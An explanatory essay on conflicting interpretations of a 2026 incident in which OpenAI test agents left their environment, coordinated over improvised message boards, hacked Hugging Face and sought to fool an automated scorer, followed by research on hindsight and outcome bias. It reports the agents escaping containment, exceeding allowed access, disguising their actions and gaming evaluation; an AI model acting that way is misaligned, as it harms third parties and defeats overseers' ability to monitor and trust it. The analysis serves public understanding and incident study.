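# Why people draw opposite lessons from the same AI incident

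## One AI incident and the opposite lessons drawn from it

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by issuing commands to computers.) The test measured how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had lowered their usual safeguards to see the most they could do. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, and hundreds joined the break-in as part of an effort to cheat on the test. Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents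 were its own. They had obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, or nearly did. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The July break-in was both. It caused limited harm, because Hugging Face had to mount an emergency response, rebuild machines and replace credentials. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that the harm might have been far greater if the agents had picked a more critical target with weaker security. Near misses are especially easy to disagree about because the serious harm did not happen, so each reader has to estimate what might have happened.

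Hardly anyone who followed the story denied that something had gone badly wrong, but people disagreed about what. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) listed three explanations people were giving in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*. Some thought the incident happened because OpenAI's models are so good, some agreed and found that alarming, and some thought it happened because OpenAI had done its job so badly. By October there were more explanations, and several of the proposed remedies worked against each other.

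### The rival lessons

Ajeya Cotra gave one of the gravest readings. She was an investigator in the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that examined the agents' behaviour under terms agreed with OpenAI. In late August she published her personal view, which focused on how quickly cheating by models had changed. Six months earlier, the typical documented case of a model cheating on a test involved a single agent that altered a file or looked up an answer. In July more than a thousand agents divided up work on projects that outlasted any one of them. Some gave up their own chance of passing so the others could learn something. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

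Cotra wrote that, compared with that earlier cheating, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins with AI systems gaining control of the company that builds them. She thought that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep their own hidden operation running inside an AI company. The July agents had made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might try harder, so there may not be another warning this clear.

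OpenAI shared some of the alarm. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the event a "warning shot" and partly blamed misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not intend. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Others wanted action from outside the companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require large developers to build a way to shut down their systems. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lieu observed that the same acts by a human would be a felony. Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

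Many security professionals saw something much more familiar. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, head of the firm Above Security, spoke of "preventable security mistakes" as opposed to "autonomous rebellion". Another executive, Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, argued that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment staying secure, the weak point is the environment and not the model. In October, the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals. According to Hermes' (2026) summary in *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue*, they attributed all the agent breakouts since July to neglected security basics.

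The irritated critics have a good argument. Engineers who run hostile code assume that its enclosure will eventually fail, so they put more barriers around the enclosure and monitor it. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, accused OpenAI of failing to make that assumption about a model trained to break into things. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

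OpenAI's own findings strongly support this side. The company already ran automated monitors on many of its other projects, but not on these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its researchers later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this view, a model that cheats is a hazard like any other, and the operator is responsible for containing it.

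Other critics objected to how the companies described the incidents. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, which software does not make, and that a company that uses the word can shift blame to its own product. He was writing mainly about cases OpenAI disclosed in September, in which its agents had got into Australian and US government databases. Klonick had already made a related argument about the July incident. She wrote that OpenAI's announcement described models so capable that they fought their way out, rather than negligence or a badly built enclosure. She said the apology was also an advertisement from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. She did not think OpenAI had staged anything, but she objected that fear of an unstoppable machine leads legislators towards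 kill switches, when the failures she saw called for compulsory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests.

Critics on the American right also suspected that the alarm was useful to the companies, but drew the reverse conclusion about regulation. *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown* (Bolt, 2026) presented "Big AI" as benefiting from regulation and control. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which concerns proposals by OpenAI's rival Anthropic and not the July break-in, describes the mechanism as regulatory capture, in which a dominant firm shapes the rules until they protect it from competition. The article compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so onerous that generic drugs never reach the market. If safety rules are costly enough, a frightening incident can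 benefit any company rich enough to comply with them.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, drew its own lesson. When its staff tried to analyse the record of the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on their own machines instead. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers respect no guardrails, that defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everybody. Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work at Hugging Face, thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders.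 Hugging Face itself, however, said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

The same event supports a warning against open weights. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs pointed out that a company can filter what its hosted model does, but nobody can add a filter to copies already downloaded. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the wider dispute as a disagreement over what the danger is. The heads of Nvidia and Meta fear that a few gatekeepers will hold the technology, while Anthropic's chief executive and more than 1,200 lab employees who petitioned for tools to slow development fear that it will spread faster than anyone can contain it.

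The critics of the companies' story take two rows below, since their remedies are opposed.

| Lesson | Who draws it | Cause they name | Remedy they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are losing control of their agents | Ajeya Cotra; Andrea Miotti; Office of Rep. Lieu | Misaligned behaviour that grows more serious as models improve | Lieu: a legal duty to build shutdown powers. Miotti: an international ban on superintelligence |
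| OpenAI neglected ordinary security | Executives quoted by Axios and CSO Online; Horatau; Heidy Khlaaf | A weak test environment and missing monitors | Stronger isolation, layered defences, systems that allow for human error |
| "Rogue AI" talk excuses the company | Higgins; Klonick | Choices by the company, which the talk of rogue machines hides | Binding rules on companies, including audits and liability |
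| The alarm serves a bid for regulation | Bolt; Washington Examiner | Exaggerated fear from which large companies profit | Resistance to rules that shut out competitors |
| Defenders need open models | Clément Delangue; Willison | Filters that stopped the defenders and not the attackers | Capable models that every defender can run |

Some people do not hold the view typical of their group. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the security specialists and the AI safety researchers in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which is more than 13,000 words long.

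### Where two readers part

Most of the people in the table had something at stake before July. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* noted that Hugging Face's business improves as open-weight models become more prominent. The executives who blamed poor security run or work for firms that sell security. METR and Redwood Research exist to study the kind of danger they were called in to examine. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column scornful of people who dismissed the incident, opens by disclosing that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

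Each of these is a prior commitment, meaning a belief, loyalty or interest that a person held before the incident and that can affect how they interpret it. Everyone has prior commitments, and some are simply expertise. They can lead to motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, but having a commitment does not prove that a person reasoned this way. Delangue had a commercial reason to praise open models, but the commercial models did refuse to help his staff.

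Listing two readers' interests will not explain their disagreement, so it is more useful to ask where their reasoning diverges. They can differ on five points: which facts they accept, what they think was foreseeable, how they judge the decisions, which cause they select, and how far they change their minds. Some of these differences are errors. Others come from different information, purposes or values, and could persist indefinitely between two careful people.

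People sometimes draw opposite lessons because they disagree about the facts. OpenAI's July announcement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intruders. Astral Codex Ten said that the attack had succeeded completely and that the Chinese open model only read the log afterwards. A reader who imagines an open model stopping an attack will think better of open models than one who imagines it reading a log, and at least one of them is wrong. Such a mistake can be blameless. Platformer reported, on the best information then available, that the agents were after the answers to their test, and corrected this when investigators found in August that the agents had already worked out how to get them.

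People who agree on every fact still disagree about whether the incident was foreseeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and Astral Codex Ten called it baffling that something so predictable could surprise him. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Someone who had seen those incidents and someone who had only followed the news could honestly have given different odds of this one on 1 July. But someone who gave the matter no thought then and now finds it obvious is probably mistaken about what they would have said.

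People disagreed about OpenAI's decision to test its models with lowered safeguards. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits described the result as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Beth Barnes of METR thought OpenAI deserved credit for running such tests at all, because they show what models can really do and a company could avoid the risk by not running them. Neither view is necessarily wrong. The judgement depends partly on how much danger to outsiders a person will accept in exchange for that knowledge, which is a question of values. It would be a mistake to condemn the decision merely because it ended badly.

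There is even more room to disagree about the cause. OpenAI listed several contributing conditions: agents that cheated, agents that took up one another's goals, safeguards and monitors that did not cover the tests, and early signs that staff noticed in late May but that the right people did not understand. The test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident came from those 198. A test designer could reasonably blame the unsolved tasks, a security engineer the missing monitors, and a legislator the absence of any law. Each has picked the condition they can change, which becomes an error if they deny that the other conditions mattered.

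People also disagree about how much to learn from the incident. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes it as the first thing to make the danger feel real to the writer. People who had expected such an event for years learned little from it, and it is reasonable for people with different expectations to change their views by different amounts. But prior views do not explain all of the disagreement. The Daily Wire (2026) granted that the hack was impressive and concerning, but took comfort from its being very different from an attack on critical infrastructure. Astral Codex Ten attacked a similar inference by the economist Tyler Cowen, comparing it to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who is worried about AI risk, also urged caution about the evidence. He warned his colleagues against claiming that the incident proved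 current alignment training useless, since he suspected that some of the models involved had never received any.

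## Establishing what happened before explaining it

People sometimes draw opposite lessons because they start from different facts, so it makes sense to settle the facts before arguing about causes or blame. This means writing a dated timeline, attaching a source to every statement in it, and sorting the statements into observed actions, inferred aims and judgements of blame. Sorting is the hard part because ordinary sentences mix the three. Someone who writes that "OpenAI's rogue agents hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers" has reported a break-in, guessed at its purpose and, with the word "rogue", suggested that the fault lies with the software and not the company.

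### A timeline with two dates

Each entry needs the date of the event and the date its source appeared. People tend to leave out the second date, but it explains a good deal, since outsiders cannot learn from a fact before someone publishes it.

In the July incident, the two dates are often months apart. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its outside review with Redwood Research. Most entries below come from OpenAI's report. One comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which compares the two reports.

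| Date of event | What happened | Source and its date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI, 26 August |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices an agent using a shared message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI, 26 August |
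| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, attacker unknown | Hugging Face, 16 July |
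| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Forlini, 26 August |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI, 21 July |

OpenAI's July statement did not mention the warnings of May and June. It was fair to the evidence published at the time for a commentator to say in July that the incident came without warning, but that claim is no longer fair to the published evidence.

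The third column also shows how much of this history relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR did not check OpenAI's report, and METR's own review concentrated on the week from 7 July. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly everything the public knows comes from a few accounts. It lists four, two of them from OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, did publish a separate account of the break-in itself on 29 July.

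Nguyen and colleagues' own timeline contains a mistake that a date and a source for each figure would have caught. Under 27 June, the day of the first alert, it lists roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. METR counted those agents and messages between 8 and 13 July, on the new message board, after OpenAI's repairs had wiped the old one. Placing the figures in June makes it look as if OpenAI's staff saw an enormous operation and let it run. Perhaps the staff should have stopped the test anyway, but these figures are not evidence for that.

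### Separating actions from aims and blame

The same alert shows how blame gets into a list of events. According to OpenAI, the responders traced the suspicious activity to the test, saw that agents had improvised a message board, and advised that stopping was not required. Nguyen and colleagues go beyond describing actions when they head this entry "Monitoring alert overridden" and the late-May entry "Initial warning signs ignored", which both imply that the staff ought to have stopped the tests. That may well be right, but it needs an argument about what the staff knew and could have done, which a timeline cannot provide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mixes reporting with judgment by stating that the company "missed and failed to act on" the signs.

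OpenAI described the early signals differently in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault, so anyone who quotes just one of them misstates how much OpenAI has conceded. The company also wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board, although its responders had identified it eight days earlier. Both can be true if the news never reached those leaders, but so far only OpenAI vouches for what they knew.

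Even a simple verb like "stopped" can imply a claim about causes. OpenAI's July statement credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion, but some commentators disputed this. METR found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not discover. Hugging Face reports cutting the agents off on 13 July. So it did shut them out, but only after much of the attack had ended.

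Aims are even harder to establish, because nobody observes them directly. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were hyperfocused on finding a solution to the test. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that the open questions included how the system had rationalised its behaviour. By August METR's team could read the reasoning that agents had written down in about 1,300 records. This is much better evidence than a guess from behaviour, but the aims still have to be inferred, since some of the records were unreliable and AI tools did much of the analysis.

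The investigators first took "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, to be a stage in a large project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually one that had been assigning work to the others. The agents also didn't all have the same aim. About 700 joined the attack, but OpenAI quotes others that found the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. The phrase "the agents wanted" is therefore shorthand for what most of them were doing.

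Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigations should not start from the model's behaviour. A model's outputs result from human decisions, they say, and investigators who ask why the model acted as it did risk building the company's defence for it. That risk is real if someone uses the model's aims to answer a question about blame, for example by saying that tests resumed on 7 July because the agents liked to cheat. People at OpenAI decided to resume the tests. But investigators can record that decision in a timeline alongside what the agents' reasoning contained, so they don't need to discard the evidence about the agents.

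### From unknown attacker to misaligned models

On 16 July Hugging Face knew a lot about what had happened on its machines but very little about who had done it. It suggested that the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safety limits broken or an open-weight model with none, but neither was true. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* presented the attack as a glimpse of a future in which defenders' AI tools fight those of adversaries, and mentioned criminals and state hackers. A day later OpenAI said one of its models was responsible, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) drew a different lesson, that capable models can be dangerous even during testing for defensive or research purposes.

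Smaller corrections followed. On 28 July OpenAI said that the "pre-release model" in its announcement was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. On 5 August its researchers told a security conference that the trouble had begun in May. Willison noticed that their timeline started with a training run, and suspected that the run was key to what went wrong. The August report partly supported his suspicion. The break-in happened during testing, but OpenAI had trained the main model at a time when agents in training already had a message board and unintended internet access.

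OpenAI made a larger revision to its account of what kind of event this was. It filed its July announcement under "Security" and said the primary lesson was that model security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It mentioned alignment only as part of one item in a list of actions. By 26 August it was describing four patterns of misalignment, including persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. In September, the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue".

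This was only partly a correction of fact, because the July announcement had already described misalignment without using the word. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written from those preliminary facts, called the event a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers did not intend. But August did add evidence. METR found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined because it would help the group's cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. If that is correct, a stronger enclosure would contain the problem without removing it, and part of the remedy has to come from training.

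The label also affected who heard about an event. In a public post quoted by SiliconANGLE, about a separate case in which its models had edited a wiki, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. The July break-in went through conventional incident response, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the connection. Once the company began to treat misalignment as a source of harm to outsiders, it looked for more kinds of event. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), it notified dozens of third parties, and its review covered agents that had only posted unwanted material on other people's sites. An update of 25 September added cases in which agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

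### What the agents were after

The other revision that altered the lesson concerned the agents' aim. According to the July announcement, they broke in "to obtain test solutions", and commentators such as Platformer described this as stealing the answers. In the test, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR says that within hours of starting the main message board, and well before attacking Hugging Face, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find material that would reveal how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

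They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the flags they already had would have passed. OpenAI noted that the effort did not improve their scores.

If the agents were stealing answers, the incident was a much larger case of a familiar kind of cheating, and keeping the answers out of reach would be an obvious precaution. If they were studying how they were scored, that precaution would have done little, and the incident is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks of AI systems. Forlini called the attack an elaborate cover-up, which is fair as long as readers know who was to be deceived. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records aimed to deceive the scorer, not people.

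The correction is strong but incomplete. METR wrote that understanding the scorer "seemed" to be the primary motive. In a post the same day, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while also explaining that most agents already had the flag. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the agents had looked for solutions elsewhere before they turned to Hugging Face. The safest timeline entry cites METR's reading of the agents' aim and notes OpenAI's different emphasis.

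### Which lessons survive the corrections

Readers can test a lesson by checking the claims it depends on. In its notice, Hugging Face warned that autonomous attack tools lower the cost of a long campaign. This assumed that an outside attacker had run one cheaply. In fact, the attack came from agents run by a leading AI company, which had given some of them far more computation for reasoning than its products allow. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what such a campaign would cost a criminal. It remains good evidence that agents can carry out a break-in from start to finish, and later reports strengthened that evidence by establishing that no human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

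Conclusions about OpenAI's next product also lost support. Astral Codex Ten called the culprit "GPT-6", a natural guess while OpenAI was describing it as a pre-release model, but the company later said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimated, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Astral Codex Ten's broader point, that the agents pursued success too hard, needs only a small correction, which is that they already had the answer and were pursuing a passing score.

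Hugging Face's lesson about blocked defenders does not depend on who the attacker was. The commercial models would have refused its staff whether the culprit was a criminal gang or OpenAI, so the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) could repeat the point unchanged after OpenAI's admission. METR's team ran into the same obstacle, and could do its work only after OpenAI switched off the filters on the model the team was using for analysis. That solution relied on special access to a closed model, which OpenAI has since offered Hugging Face too. The evidence that defenders need capable models is solid whoever the attacker was. Concluding that they need open models also requires an argument about who can count on being given an exemption.

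The lesson about containment is just as robust, because it does not depend on the agents' aim or the name of the model. In every version since 21 July, agents left an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed and entered another company's systems, and OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until Hugging Face had announced it.

### Why the first account persists

Corrections do not reach everyone who read the original. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry dated 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that played the minor part. OpenAI's July announcement has dated updates at the top, but the text below them still refers to a "pre-release model" and to the search for test solutions. Keeping the original wording is honest and lets readers trace the changes,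 but anyone who skips the updates will read only the uncorrected account.

Even people who read a correction may keep using the information it corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, many still relied on the paint and gas. Correcting the report immediately worked no better than correcting it later.

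The experimenters also found that the false detail was hard to give up because it explained the fire. Without it, participants had no cause, and people seem to prefer a complete story that is partly wrong to a correct but incomplete one. When the correction came with evidence of arson, which gave participants another cause, they referred to the paint and gas much less.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 such studies, with more than 6,500 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020). On average, a small effect of the false information remained after correction. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source of the false information, and worse when that source was credible, when people had met the false information repeatedly, or when time had passed before the correction. The finding about delay does not fit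 Johnson and Seifert's result on timing.

These findings suggest that the story of the stolen answers would be hard to correct. It came from the company that ran the test, the press repeated it, and METR published a different account only five weeks later. It is also simpler than the truth about the scorer, which takes a paragraph to explain. A correction should therefore not only deny the theft but also explain that the agents already had the answers and broke in to learn how the scorer would check them. The experiments are only a partial guide here, because their participants read about an invented fire and were told plainly that one detail was false. OpenAI issued no such plain retraction to readers of the August reports, so some people who still talk about stolen answers may simply have believed the company's latest post.

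## Judging decisions by what was known at the time

Readers who agree on a timeline usually go on to judge the people in it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Anyone who judges that decision today knows about the break-in, which had not yet happened when OpenAI made it. That knowledge can distort the judgement in two ways that people often confuse.

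Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. It makes readers overestimate how likely the break-in looked on 7 July. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision maker knew at the time. It can distort readers' judgment of the decision even when they estimate that likelihood correctly.

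### A test release with a 5% risk

In a hypothetical example, a company wants 200 volunteers to try an early version of an agent that organises people's files. Its safety team estimates a 5% chance that the agent will destroy files during the trial, which would cost the volunteers $2 million. The company expects the trial to reveal flaws that would be worth $150,000 to fix early. Spending $30,000 on backups would cut the chance of a lasting loss to 1%.

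| Option | Benefit of the trial | Cost of backups | Expected loss of files | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trial without backups | $150,000 | $0 | 5% of $2 million = $100,000 | +$50,000 |
| Trial with backups | $150,000 | $30,000 | 1% of $2 million = $20,000 | +$100,000 |

The company runs the trial without backups. This is a poor decision because the company rejected a better option it knew about, but on these figures it is still better than running no trial. Both judgements hold whatever happens next, and in 19 out of 20 such trials the volunteers lose nothing.

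Suppose the agent destroys files. A reader with hindsight bias thinks the risk must have looked more like 10%. At 10% the expected loss is $200,000, so this reader concludes that the company should not have run the trial. A reader with outcome bias accepts the 5% figure but judges the decision more harshly than if the files had survived. If the files survive, the same bias leads readers to judge the decision more favorably, and they are less likely to ask about the backups.

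Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think a company has no right to risk other people's files. Their disagreement is about values and involves neither bias.

### How knowing the outcome changes the odds

The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and a healthcare safety journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were given a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four endings.

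Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across four events, and in every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. That roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and the least expected endings rose most in proportion. Doubling the odds would raise the 5% risk in the file trial to a little over 9%, which is above the 7.5% beyond which the trial without backups looks worse than no trial.

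The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An early alert in an AI company's records may similarly look like one fact among many until the reader knows what followed it.

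When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they had not known the ending, they still rated the ending they had been told 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told it. Another 94 students tried to guess how people who did not know the ending would answer, and they were off by nearly as much. In a separate study with Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

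Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, and found an average effect of d = 0.60 among 890 participants. (The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) A second study in the same paper, with 608 participants, found d = 0.40, but it repeated a 1977 experiment on judgements about the future, so it supports the general phenomenon more than the 1975 result.

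Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not, and the pooled effect across all comparisons was only d = 0.12. An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for the original paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has a very similar title to the Brazilian study and reports its result in almost the same words. The two may well describe the same data, which would leave one success and one failure.

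Larger reviews suggest that the bias is real but fairly small on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a similar d of 0.39 across 95 studies. The 1991 review also estimated how many people might make a different decision because of the bias. Its estimates ranged from 0% to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and on what people learned about the outcome. These percentages are too low to justify dismissing any particular critic as biased by hindsight, but an effect of this size could change the majority on a jury or a board of inquiry.

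Christensen-Szalanski and Willham inferred from an asymmetry in the results that the main causes of hindsight bias were probably cognitive rather than motivational. People absorb the outcome into their understanding of the event and then cannot easily remove it. If so, even a critic with no grudge against OpenAI can overestimate what the company should have foreseen.

The bias also takes several forms, which may partly explain the mixed record. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish misremembering a prediction ("I said it would happen") from believing the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen") and believing one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). These forms can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, but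 they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened.

### Good decisions that end badly

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to hold the probability of each outcome fixed. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this with medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition and has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

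Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind such decisions, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student saw both versions, placed far apart in a list of 15 cases, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Still, across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher only 9% of the time.

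The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count when judging a decision. Seven said no, yet outcomes affected their judgments too. The same was true of four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes.

In another experiment, the better decision maker was the one who lost. Students imagined a classmate choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. One deck was ordinary and the other held an unknown mix of red and black cards. The classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one, after winning in one version and after losing in another. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests the unknown deck holds more black cards. But 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and only one became less willing. For the loser, three became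 more willing and 12 became less willing.

A much larger replication confirmed the medical result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly, including one about the 8% death rate, before they could continue. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the effect was d = 0.77. Among the 44 people who thought that outcomes should not count, the effect was still d = 0.64.

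These effects are much larger than the average for hindsight bias, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the replication used only one scenario. They suggest that establishing what risk the developer foresaw will not settle an argument about an AI incident. If two people both read "5%" in the company's memo, the one thinking about the destroyed files will probably judge the decision more harshly.

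### Opposite verdicts on the same choice

Aiyer and colleagues had no group that judged the operation before knowing how it ended, so their results don't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them. The experiments in *Moral Hindsight* included such a group, using moral dilemmas in which an action might have harmful side effects. People who knew that the harm had occurred judged the action less permissible than people who were still uncertain, while people who knew that no harm had occurred judged it more permissible. Two people who would have judged an action the same way beforehand can therefore disagree about it if one learns that it caused harm and the other learns that it did not.

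Hindsight bias and blame can also reinforce each other. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more likely beforehand, and so judged the person responsible to be more negligent. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2018) had already traced the effect of outcomes on moral judgement to these differences in perceived probability. Punishment seems to work differently, since Nobes et al. (2023) found that people assigned severe punishment only when they thought someone had been negligent and the result was also bad.

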